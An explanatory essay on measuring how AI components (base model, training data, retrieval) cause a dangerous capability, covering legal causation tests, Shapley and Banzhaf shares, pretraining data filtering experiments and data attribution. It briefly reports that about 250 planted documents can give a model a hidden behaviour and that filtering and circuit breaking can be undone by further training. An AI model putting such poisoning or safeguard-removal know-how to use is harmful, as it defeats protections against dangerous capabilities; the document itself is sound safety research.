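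The 2005 definition and the NESS test can differ on whether something that played no part in events was a cause. Suppose a document in the search index contains the procedure, but someone has switched the search tool off. The model answers from memory, which it does only when the tool is off. Beckers gives an example with this structure in symbols. The 2005 definition counts the document as a cause of the answer, because the answer would depend on it if the tool were on. The NESS test does not, because nobody searched the index. The NESS test seems better here for an investigator asking where the answer came from.

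However, the NESS test can count the removal of one source as a cause of the dangerous answer. Suppose the developer filters the specialist text out of the training data, so D = 0. Without D, the model can't answer from memory, so it searches, finds the procedure and answers. Each step is a direct NESS cause of the next, so the test counts the developer's filtering as a cause of the answer. Beckers calls a parallel result "unacceptable". In that example, Suzy does not throw her rock and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, but the NESS test counts Suzy's failure to throw as a cause of the breakage.

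His solution, the counterfactual NESS definition, counts a NESS cause as a cause only if it has some alternative value that would not produce the same outcome along the same path, or along any part of it. The absence of D produces the answer through M and then S. The presence of D would produce the same answer through M alone, which is part of that path, so the absence of D is not a cause.

In the original run, D is present and the model answers from memory, so the path consists of M alone. Without D, the model would have reached the answer only by a path that includes S, so D meets the new condition and remains a cause. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens was stricter, requiring an alternative that would not produce the outcome by any path. Under that definition, D would not be a cause even when the model answered from memory, because without D the model would still have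 reached the answer through the search tool.

### Does the test assume what it defines?

Fumerton and Kress argue that the test works only if we already understand causation. They discuss a ship that cannot reach port because a collapsed bridge blocks the river. A second bridge has also collapsed farther along. Wright had said the second collapse was not a cause of the delay, because the ship never got that far. But given the second collapse, the ship's position and the lack of another route, the laws of nature guarantee the ship will not arrive. The second collapse therefore seems to be a necessary element of a sufficient set.

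Wright needs a narrower kind of sufficiency, in which the conditions bring about the result rather than merely guarantee it. A falling barometer, for example, helps us predict a storm but does not cause one. Fumerton and Kress argue that Wright cannot explain this narrower kind without using the idea of causation, which makes his definition of causation circular.

Wright replied that he had always meant causal sufficiency. The conditions must lead to the result, not the other way around, and every condition in the causal law must actually occur. The ship never reached the second bridge, so one of those conditions was missing. This answers the bridge example, but the test is still circular because it relies on causal laws, which Wright says we learn from observation and experiment.

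This weakness is tolerable for AI components. Beckers points out that structural equations also take causal mechanisms for granted. Engineers who wrote the software that sends a query and returns a page know which event leads to which, so they can use the NESS test without a theory of causation. The test can't reveal an unknown mechanism, though. If researchers don't know how a model combines a remembered fact with a retrieved page, they have to find out by experiment before they can list the sufficient sets.

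Fumerton and Kress also object that the test assumes a deterministic world. Suppose someone plants a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom decays, and it explodes after five minutes. Nothing beforehand was sufficient for the explosion, so planting the bomb was not a NESS cause of it. The but-for test correctly identifies planting the bomb as a cause, but it also fails if a neighbor has planted a second bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later.

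Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Beckers's framework can account for this because its background conditions can include noise. For a single run, researchers can include the random draws in the background conditions and ask what was sufficient given those draws. For a capability, they can define the outcome as reaching a threshold score over many runs. Chance can still affect the result when a score is close to the threshold, so they may need to repeat the whole test.

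### Two missing safeguards

Overdetermination can also involve omissions. Fischer discusses an Alabama case in which a company rented out a car with bad brakes and the driver hit a pedestrian without braking. Repairing the brakes alone would not have helped, because the driver did not use them, and braking alone would not have helped, because the brakes did not work. Neither omission was a but-for cause, and the court cleared the rental company.

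Wright defended that result in 1985 by arguing that bad brakes have an effect only if someone tries to use them, so the driver's failure to use them preempted the company's failure. Fischer showed that the argument works equally well in reverse. Failing to use the brakes has an effect only if they work, so the company's failure would have preempted the driver's. Fischer concluded that such cases depend on policy, or on an intuition about causation that the NESS test does not capture.

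In reply, Wright appealed to the order in which a safeguard operates. Braking begins when the driver presses the pedal. If nobody presses it, the condition of the brakes has no effect. He contrasted this with an example from Hart and Honoré, in which two people must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire and neither does. Neither switch depends on the other, so both omissions are causes of the fire.

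The three-component system resembles the two switches. Suppose one company fails to filter the specialist text out of the training data, and another fails to block it in the search results. Neither filter alone would have prevented the capability, because the model could have used the other source. Since the filters work independently, both omissions are duplicative causes of the capability. But in a run where the model answers from memory, the missing search filter does not contribute to the answer.

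Other safeguards operate in sequence, and Wright's reply is less convincing for these. Suppose a provider never installs a monitor to detect dangerous conversations, and the staff who should act on its warnings would have ignored them anyway. If the monitor is supposed to sound an alarm, the alarm comes first, so the missing monitor is the cause. If the staff are supposed to check a screen for warnings, their checking arguably comes first, as pressing the pedal does, so their neglect is the cause. It is odd that the answer depends on how the warnings would have reached the staff.

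Beckers's version gives a simpler answer. If a safeguard needs two things and both are missing, each absence is a NESS cause of its failure. A court may still need to decide whether the provider or the staff pays. To make the safeguard work, the provider has to install the monitor and make sure someone acts on its warnings.

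## From yes or no to how much: dividing a capability among its components

Under the NESS test, B, D and R are all causes of the capability in the three-component system, but the test does not rank them. We could rank B first because it is also a but-for cause, but that approach fails when no component is necessary. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) discusses a case with four factors, in which *a* is sufficient with any one of *b*, *c* and *d*, and *b*, *c* and *d* together are sufficient without *a*. None of the four is necessary, yet *a* seems to contribute more than the others.

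A component's size doesn't determine its rank either. Suppose a proposal needs 51 votes and passes because one member with 35 votes and another with 20 both support it. Braham and van Hees treat the two members as equal causes because the proposal needed both. Similarly, if a system needs both a huge dataset and a single document to have a capability, the dataset doesn't contribute more just because it is larger.

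To say which component contributed most, we need a rule that turns facts about combinations of components into numbers. Several such rules exist, and they give different numbers.

### Three measures on the same system

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. To apply it to the three-component system, we add the components one at a time, in every possible order, and note which one completes the capability in each order.

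| Order of adding | Component that completes the capability |
|---|---|
| B, D, R | D |
| B, R, D | R |
| D, B, R | B |
| D, R, B | B |
| R, B, D | B |
| R, D, B | B |

B completes the capability in four of the six orders, and D and R complete it in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for B and 1/6 each for D and R. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, get the same values for three firms that poison a fish pond. The fish die if the pond contains more than 75 units of a chemical. One firm releases 50 units and the other two release 30 each, so the fish die only if the pond receives the chemical from the large firm and at least one of the small ones.

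The general formula uses combinations instead of orders. Let v(S) be the value of a set of components S, which here is 1 if the set has the capability and 0 if it does not. If there are n components in total and s of them are in S, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where the sum covers every set S that contains i. For B, the last bracket equals 1 for {B, D}, {B, R} and {B, D, R}. Their weights are 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 2/3.

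The normalized Banzhaf index, which began as a measure of voting power, does not depend on the order in which components are added. For each component, it counts the sufficient sets in which that component is critical, meaning the set would not be sufficient without it.

| Sufficient set | Critical components |
|---|---|
| B and D | B, D |
| B and R | B, R |
| B, D and R | B |

B is critical three times, and D and R once each. Dividing by the total of five gives B 3/5, and D and R 1/5 each. Braham and van Hees favor this index because each count is one way the component passes the NESS test.

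They considered counting only minimal sufficient sets, which would give B 1/2 of the credit and D and R 1/4 each, but found that this can produce absurd rankings. For example, suppose a five-member committee approves a proposal if the first member supports it or if at least three of the other four do. If all five vote in favor, counting minimal sets gives the first member 1/13 of the credit and each of the others 3/13, although the first member could have passed the proposal alone. Counting every set in which a member is critical gives the first member 11/23 and the others 3/23 each.

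In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure how close an outcome is to depending on one factor. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it a but-for cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1. In the three-component system, B has a degree of 1 because it is already a but-for cause. D becomes a but-for cause only after we remove R, and R only after we remove D, so each has a degree of 1/2.

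| Measure | B | D | R | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How much does the component add on average, over all orders? |
| Normalized Banzhaf index | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | Of all the times any component is critical, what fraction belong to this one? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How many other changes would make this component a but-for cause? |

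The degrees of responsibility add up to 2 instead of 1, so they are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

The Shapley and Banzhaf shares do not predict what happens when a developer removes a component. Removing D, which has a Shapley value of 1/6, changes nothing, but removing both D and R ends the capability, even though their values total only 1/3. The degree of responsibility is more useful here. D's degree of 1/2 means that removing D makes a difference only after the developer has removed one other component. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check fault tolerance, since a reliable system should have no component with a high degree. For a dangerous capability, low degrees are a problem because they mean that backup components can keep the capability working when a developer removes one.

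A developer deciding whether to filter out D may not know whether users will connect a retrieval tool, R. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for this uncertainty by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations that someone considers possible. D's degree of responsibility is 1 without R and 1/2 with it, so if the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that users will add R, D's degree of blame is 3/4.

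### Shares can hide how much a component matters

In *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, Felsenthal and Machover (2008) object to measuring contributions as shares of a fixed total. They compare two committees of three, one that needs a majority to pass a proposal and one that needs a unanimous vote. If everyone votes in favor, each member gets a third of the credit in both committees, even though a single member could have blocked the proposal only in the committee that needs a unanimous vote.

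The same problem would arise with two AI systems, one that needs all three of its components and one that needs any two of its three. Each component's share is 1/3 in both systems, but removing one component disables only the system that needs all three.

Felsenthal and Machover instead propose dividing the number of sets in which a member is critical by the number of sufficient sets. Each member then scores 1 under unanimity and 1/2 under majority rule. In the three-component system, B scores 1 and D and R score 1/3 each. This seems a better summary for someone deciding what to remove, although the scores are no longer shares of the capability that add up to 1.

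### Upgrading the model and the scaffold

Another problem with graded scores is that the effect of one component can depend on which others are present. Suppose a developer upgrades both the model and the scaffold of a system, then tests all four combinations of old and new versions. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 30 |
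| Strong model | 40 | 90 |

The rich scaffold adds 20 points to the weak model's score and 50 to the strong model's. Switching from the weak model to the strong one adds 30 points with the plain scaffold and 60 with the rich one. The two upgrades interact, because together they add 80 points, while the effects of each upgrade alone sum to 50.

If the developer upgrades the model first, the model seems to add 30 points and the scaffold 50. If the scaffold comes first, it seems to add 20 and the model 60. Whichever upgrade comes second looks more important, so the order in which a product was developed is a poor guide to what each part contributes. Reversing each upgrade separately in the finished system doesn't divide the gain correctly either, because the losses are 50 points for the scaffold and 60 for the model, which add up to 110, more than the total gain of 80.

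The Shapley value averages each component's gain across the two orders. The scaffold's share is (20 + 50)/2 = 35 and the model's is (30 + 60)/2 = 45, which add up to 80. These shares divide the gain over the weak model and plain scaffold, so a different starting point would change them.

*On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) describes another way to get this result. Each group of players has a "dividend", which is what the group produces beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups within it. The scaffold alone has a dividend of 20, the model alone has 30, and the pair has the remaining 30. Splitting the pair's dividend equally gives the scaffold 20 + 15 = 35 and the model 30 + 15 = 45. The Shapley value therefore rests on a decision to split the joint gain equally.

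### The case for the Shapley value

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Null player:** a component that never changes the result gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two components that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- **Additivity:** if we add two sets of results together, each component's share of the sum is the sum of its shares.

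The first three axioms are hard to dispute once we have decided to divide a total. Ferey and Dehez defend additivity with the example of polluters who destroy two fish farms. They argue that what each polluter owes should not depend on whether a court considers the farms together or separately. Braham and van Hees had already criticized additivity in 2009 because combining two situations creates a new causal structure, and they saw no reason to expect its shares to be sums of the old ones.

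Additivity makes sense for test scores, because we can add points from a chemistry test to points from a programming test. It makes less sense for a dangerous capability defined by a threshold, since passing a combined threshold is not the sum of passing two separate ones. Setting a threshold can also change the shares considerably, as it does with the four scores above.

| What we divide | Model's share | Scaffold's share |
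|---|---|---|
| The gain of 80 points | 56% | 44% |
| Reaching a threshold of 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Reaching a threshold of 35 | 100% | 0% |
| Reaching a threshold of 80 | 50% | 50% |

At a threshold of 35, the strong model passes with either scaffold and the weak model fails with both, so the model gets all the credit. The model and scaffold get equal shares at 25 because either upgrade alone is enough to reach it, and at 80 because both upgrades are needed.

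Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires testing every combination of components, which is impractical when there are many components. Methods such as Data Shapley, which divides a model's performance among its training examples, therefore estimate the value.

### How many components are there?

A more serious objection is that the shares depend on how we count the components. Suppose D consists of two texts, each containing all the specialist information the system needs. If we list them separately, the rule becomes "B and (D₁ or D₂ or R)". B completes the capability in every order except those where it comes first, so its Shapley value is now 3/4. The other three components have 1/12 each.

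| | D counted as one component | D counted as two texts |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of B | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Shapley value of R | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Banzhaf share of B | 3/5 | 7/10 |
| Banzhaf share of R | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| Degree of responsibility of B | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility of R | 1/2 | 1/3 |

R's share has halved although nothing in the system has changed. Felsenthal and Machover's measure has the same weakness, since R's score falls from 1/3 to 1/7. If D contained a thousand such texts, listing them separately would cut R's Shapley value to about one in a million. A company that supplies the retrieval tool would have an obvious reason to list them this way.

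Regrouping components causes similar trouble. Braham and van Hees describe three firms that each release enough poison to kill all the fish in a river, so each has a share of 1/3. If one firm buys another and keeps releasing both amounts of poison, a count by firm gives the two remaining firms 1/2 each. They argue that the larger firm should have 2/3, because the same three actions took place. They therefore calculate a share for each action and add up the shares for each firm.

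Felsenthal and Machover show that a merger can even reduce the larger member's share. In their example, a proposal needs 11 votes, and seven members with 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes all support it. The largest member's Banzhaf share is 11/23, or 47.8%. If that member buys one of the single votes, its share falls to 17/36, or 47.2%. Counting by action would avoid this, but it requires a natural unit of action. One unit of poison is much like another, but training data has no obvious unit because we could count websites, documents or sentences.

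Researchers could also divide the capability in two stages, first calculating shares for B, D and R, and then dividing D's share of 1/6 between its two texts. R would keep its 1/6 however many texts D contained. This makes sense if a developer would remove the texts together, as one filter might do, but someone still has to choose the groups.

### Sharing liability

When several people are liable for one injury, courts have to decide how much each should pay. A volume of the third Restatement of Torts published in 2000 recommends dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches this procedure.

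The Shapley value can be used to divide liability for injuries that happen in sequence. Suppose a driver causes an injury worth $60,000, and a surgeon's mistake then adds $40,000. The additional injury would not have happened without the accident, so the Shapley value splits the $40,000 equally between them. The driver pays $80,000 and the surgeon pays $20,000. A judge who thinks the surgeon was more careless can assign the surgeon a larger part of the $40,000, but the driver always pays for the original injury. A base model and its fine-tuning have a similar structure, since fine-tuning achieves little without a base model.

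Ferey and Dehez call a division "unobjectionable" if no person or group pays less than the harm they would have caused alone, or more than the harm they added to what the others would have caused. In the two-upgrade example, any division that gives the scaffold between 20 and 50 points and the model the rest passes this test. The Shapley value is in the middle of that range.

The test works badly with overdetermination, where Ferey and Dehez note that the results would differ. In the three-component system, D and R each add nothing when the other is present, so the only division that passes the test gives everything to B, and the Shapley value fails. For two merged fires, no division passes, because each person who started a fire would have to pay at least the full damage and at most nothing. In their paper on overdetermination, Ferey and Dehez say that making the one necessary polluter pay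 for everything could "hardly be considered fair". They may be right, but accepting this means giving up the test that supported the Shapley value in simpler cases.

Other scholars have extended the method to new kinds of harm. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* argues that the Shapley value is the best way to divide the compensation owed by companies that broke competition law together.

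Someone with only part of the responsibility can still have to pay for all the damage, and people with equal shares can deserve different amounts of blame. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but under the American rule of joint and several liability, the owner can collect the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. Braham and van Hees describe a junior officer who orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, who could have overruled the order, stays silent. Their index gives the two officers equal shares, but Braham and van Hees consider the senior officer more responsible.

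### Is a share a fact or a convention?

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that causation does not come in degrees. They use their own paper as an example. If one author had the idea, another spent the most hours on it, and a third wrote most of the words, we can't say who contributed most until we specify what we are measuring, such as ideas, time or words. These are all real quantities, but there is no special reason to call any one of them the amount of causation. They recommend using whichever quantity matters for the purpose and dropping the idea of a degree of causation.

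Supporters of degrees of causation can reply that there are several legitimate kinds, one for each purpose. Baron and colleagues answer that it is then unclear why all of them should count as degrees of causation. The dispute matters little for AI components, because both sides accept that the underlying quantities are real and that different purposes call for different ones.

The shares in this section are partly factual and partly conventional. In the example, the scaffold adds 20 points to the weak model and 50 to the strong one, and 30 of the 80 points appear only when both upgrades are present. Those are facts, but nothing about the system determines how much of the 30 belongs to the scaffold. Splitting it equally is a convention, and Dehez accordingly describes the Shapley value as "more of a normative tool". Researchers who report a share should therefore also publish the four scores,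 so that readers can apply a different rule.

Baron and colleagues limit their argument to the causes of particular events. They find it plausible that one general cause can be stronger than another, as when smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in a given population. This suggests that we can make a component's contribution a matter of fact by measuring its average effect across the systems people actually use. The Shapley value of 35 is the scaffold's average effect if half of those systems have the weak model and half have the strong one. If 80% have the weak model, the average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 points.

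## Training data: removing it and estimating its contribution

Developers can apply the but-for test to training data directly, by training one model with a body of text and another without it. Each comparison needs a new training run, so researchers have also looked for ways to estimate the text's contribution using an already trained model. Overdetermination complicates both approaches, because the same facts appear many times in large datasets.

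### A model trained without dual-use biology

The cleanest experiment of this kind is by O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models were the real counterpart of the three-component system. They trained several models from scratch, each with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights. Training began with 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text from about 410 million documents, followed by 50 billion more tokens with a higher proportion of scientific material.

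To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract a list of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on dual-use biology. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. The strict version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Even the version that used more computing power added less than 1% to the total needed for training.

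To keep compute equal, the researchers used some of the remaining text twice when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The experiment therefore compares training on specialist text with extra training on general text.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions about harmless knowledge that tends to accompany knowledge of biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, in which they never showed the model the options side by side and instead checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

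| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Biology, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced the cloze score to chance and left general ability about the same. The multiple-choice score stayed ten points above chance, but some of that may come from cues in the options. When the researchers trained models on deliberately false biology text to try to suppress the knowledge further, the scores often rose. They suspect that the false text made the models better at exploiting such cues.

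The two filters gave similar results, so the documents that the classifier put back contributed little to the biology scores. This narrows down which text mattered, although the removed text was still extensive and varied.

The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Since further training tends to bring out abilities that a model already has, this resistance suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. However, the models were weak by current standards.

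### Reading the result with both legal tests

The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. On the cloze test, the unfiltered model scores above 30% from memory, but the filtered model does not. If we set the threshold at 30%, the pattern is the same as in the three-component system.

| | No passage | Passage supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist text in the training data | passes | passes |
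| Specialist text filtered out | fails | passes |

Like D, the specialist text is a but-for cause only when the model is not given a passage. When the model has been trained on the text and is also given a passage, both are NESS causes. O'Brien and colleagues' main result and their open-book result are therefore consistent, but they apply to two different systems. Filtering removes the capability only if the system cannot look things up.

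What counts as a cause also depends on the threshold. These models knew little biology even without filtering. If the threshold were too high for them to reach from memory, the specialist text would not be sufficient even with a competent base model. The passage would then be a but-for cause, and the specialist text would not be a cause at all.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after pretraining that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Unlike filtering, it made the models worse at using the supplied passage. In the three-component system, filtering removes D, while circuit breaking damages the part of B that both D and R rely on, so it affects both minimal sufficient sets. However, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further, even on unrelated text.

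### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A mostly harmless document can contain one sentence that teaches the unwanted knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from short French quotations in some of its English training documents. A document filter strict enough to catch every such sentence would also delete a lot of harmless text.

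The paper therefore filters individual tokens. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tries to preserve biology, a neighboring subject. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

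Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, across sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The largest token-filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

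These ratios measure how much the medical text contributed, not whether it was necessary. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly. A large enough filtered model might therefore reach a threshold that a smaller one does not.

The evidence also comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that another team found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion weights. Some companies with much larger models mention filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the result.

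### Models of genomes and proteins

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and those of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, we don't know how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. Low scores on viruses would therefore not show that the missing data was the reason.

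Maiwald and colleagues made this kind of comparison for ESM-2, another protein model, by training filtered and unfiltered versions at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. One test measured how well the models ranked the effects of mutations, with 1 as a perfect score. Going from the smallest size to the largest raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071. On other proteins, the unfiltered model gained 0.232 and the filtered model 0.231.

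When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mostly on those families. Data on one family did little to replace data on another, so overdetermination seems weaker here than in ordinary text. Further training largely restored the lost performance, so filtering was not a lasting safeguard. The tests also measure prediction, and nobody has established how prediction scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

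### Twenty documents that state the same fact

If a model can learn a fact from any five of seven documents, but not from fewer than five, a developer can prevent it from learning the fact by removing three. If 20 documents state the fact and any five are still enough, the developer has to remove 16.

As before, every document is a NESS cause and none is a but-for cause. But each document's degree of responsibility falls from 1/3 to 1/16, because a document now becomes a but-for cause only after the developer removes 15 others.

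In tests, the list of terms O'Brien and colleagues used for filtering caught about 98% of the documents it was meant to catch. The table is based on the assumption that a filter is equally likely to catch each document, independently of the others.

| Documents stating the fact | Share the filter catches | Average number left | Chance that the model does not learn the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 4 | 63% |
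| 20 | 90% | 2 | 96% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.4 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 20 | under 0.01% |

A filter that catches almost every document containing a fact can work when the fact is rare but fail when it is common, because its success depends on the number of documents it misses. Real filters probably do worse than this suggests, since they tend to miss similar documents together, such as those in another language.

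The example assumes that a fixed number of documents is enough, however large the dataset. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to give a model a hidden behavior, provides some support for this. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that as few as 250 such documents can be enough, regardless of the model's size. That number does not apply directly to the example, because planting a behavior is different from teaching a fact.

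Experiments with real facts show the same kind of redundancy. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its training data and saved copies from different stages of training. They took a saved copy, changed the next stretch of data and repeated that part of the training. For example, to test whether the model would still learn that Paris is the capital of France, they replaced every document in that stretch mentioning both Paris and France.

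Across the facts they targeted, this meant replacing between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell, but it stayed at least 30 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was between 17% and 44% of the data. The remaining knowledge may have come from earlier training data, which they did not change, or from chains of facts spread over several documents.

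In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch so that earlier training data could not affect the results. They removed from the training data the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. On 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covers well, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

That small drop is the net result of larger losses and gains. The full model got about 660 of the facts right, and the filtered model failed on 261 of those. It also got roughly 160 facts right that the full model had got wrong. For instance, removing sentences about Warsaw made Warsaw a less likely answer to questions about other capitals, so the model could correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the sentences barely mattered, even though the filtered model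 failed on about 40% of the facts the full model had got right.

A model can also learn a fact in one language and recall it in another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed the Persian sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, but the model still answered many of the questions correctly in Persian. The researchers decided they had to remove every Persian sentence about the subject to be reasonably sure the model had not seen the fact in that language.

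### Estimating contributions without retraining

No one can retrain a large model once for every document. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result instead. If a model has trained on n examples, the estimated effect of removing example z on the model's loss for a question q is

(1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L measures how badly the model predicts something. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z would change if we adjusted each weight slightly. The Hessian H measures the curvature of the average training loss, which is how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. H⁻¹∇L(z), divided by n, is therefore roughly how far the weights would move if the model were trained without z. Multiplying by ∇L(q) converts that movement into a change in the loss on q. A positive result means z was helping the model predict q.

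Suppose, for example, that we fit a model with a single weight to ten measurements that average 5, one of which is 14. If the loss is half the squared error, the best weight is 5, the gradient for the measurement of 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing this measurement would move the weight by −0.9. The other nine measurements average 4, so the weight would actually move by −1. The estimate is slightly too small because it extrapolates from a tiny change.

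The formula is harder to apply to language models because it assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that developers rarely train neural networks that far. The usual corrections change what the formula estimates. H is also too large to compute with directly, so researchers approximate it with methods such as TRAK and EK-FAC.

To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record how each one performs. They then fit a formula that predicts performance by adding up a weight for every example in the subset. With these weights, they can predict how removing other sets of examples would affect performance without more training, but the initial runs take a lot of compute.

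Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to training examples, which requires retraining the model repeatedly. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), this retraining is infeasible for even moderately sized models. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes In-Run Data Shapley, a version that uses less compute by approximating the values during a single training run.

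With 20 documents of which any five are enough, these methods give very different scores to the same document.

| Method | Score for one document |
|---|---|
| Removing it and retraining | 0 |
| Influence function | close to 0 |
| Datamodel, with half of the documents in each subset | 0.007 |
| Datamodel, with a fifth of the documents in each subset | 0.22 |
| Data Shapley | 0.05 |

The Shapley value is 1/20 because the documents are interchangeable. The datamodel's weight is the chance that a subset contains exactly four of the other 19 documents, because the twentieth makes a difference only in that case. If each subset includes about half of the documents, it usually has around ten of them, so one more rarely matters. If it includes a fifth, it typically has about four. Reducing the subset size from a half to a fifth therefore raises the weight by a factor of about 30.

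The influence function gives a score close to zero partly because of the loss it uses. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient for a word shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that word. If p is 0.99, only 1% of the signal remains. As a model learns a fact better, each document it learned the fact from therefore seems to matter less.

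### Checking the estimates against real retraining

Researchers can check an estimate of some data's contribution by removing the data, retraining the model and comparing the result with the estimate. This is difficult for single examples, because their effects are smaller than the random variation between training runs. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same training on the same data. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), predictions of how removing one example would affect a small network had almost no correlation with the results of individual retraining runs. The effects became visible only when the researchers averaged over many runs.

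Averaging over random starting points requires many training runs. To check the effect of removing single examples, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 starting points and trained 51 models from each, one on all the data and 50 with one example missing. That took 2,550 training runs, even though the model was a small version of GPT-2 and the dataset had only 1,024 sequences.

Developers who filter data remove large groups of documents, so they most need to predict the effect of removing a group. The standard method adds up the scores of the group's members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) criticizes this method for treating examples as independent, which they rarely are. If 20 documents state the same fact, each might score zero because the other 19 still teach it. Adding up those scores would predict that removing all 20 has no effect, when in fact the model would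 not learn the fact. The paper adds a term for interactions between examples, and its estimates matched the effects of real group removals better than those of earlier methods.

Yu and colleagues tested how well attribution methods handle redundancy, where many documents teach the same fact. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one, and measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. As they increased the number of documents per fact from one to 50, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout.

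Using a loss without the 1 − p factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document improved the results. The new loss also helped on another benchmark, where removing the top-ranked documents and retraining reduced accuracy by 40% with the corrected ranking, compared with 8% with TRAK's original ranking.

A redundant document should score zero if the aim is to estimate what would happen without that one document. Yu and colleagues' main benchmark instead rewards a method for finding every document that taught the fact, which is closer to the NESS test. Researchers who compare attribution methods should say which aim they have, because a method can be good at one and bad at the other.

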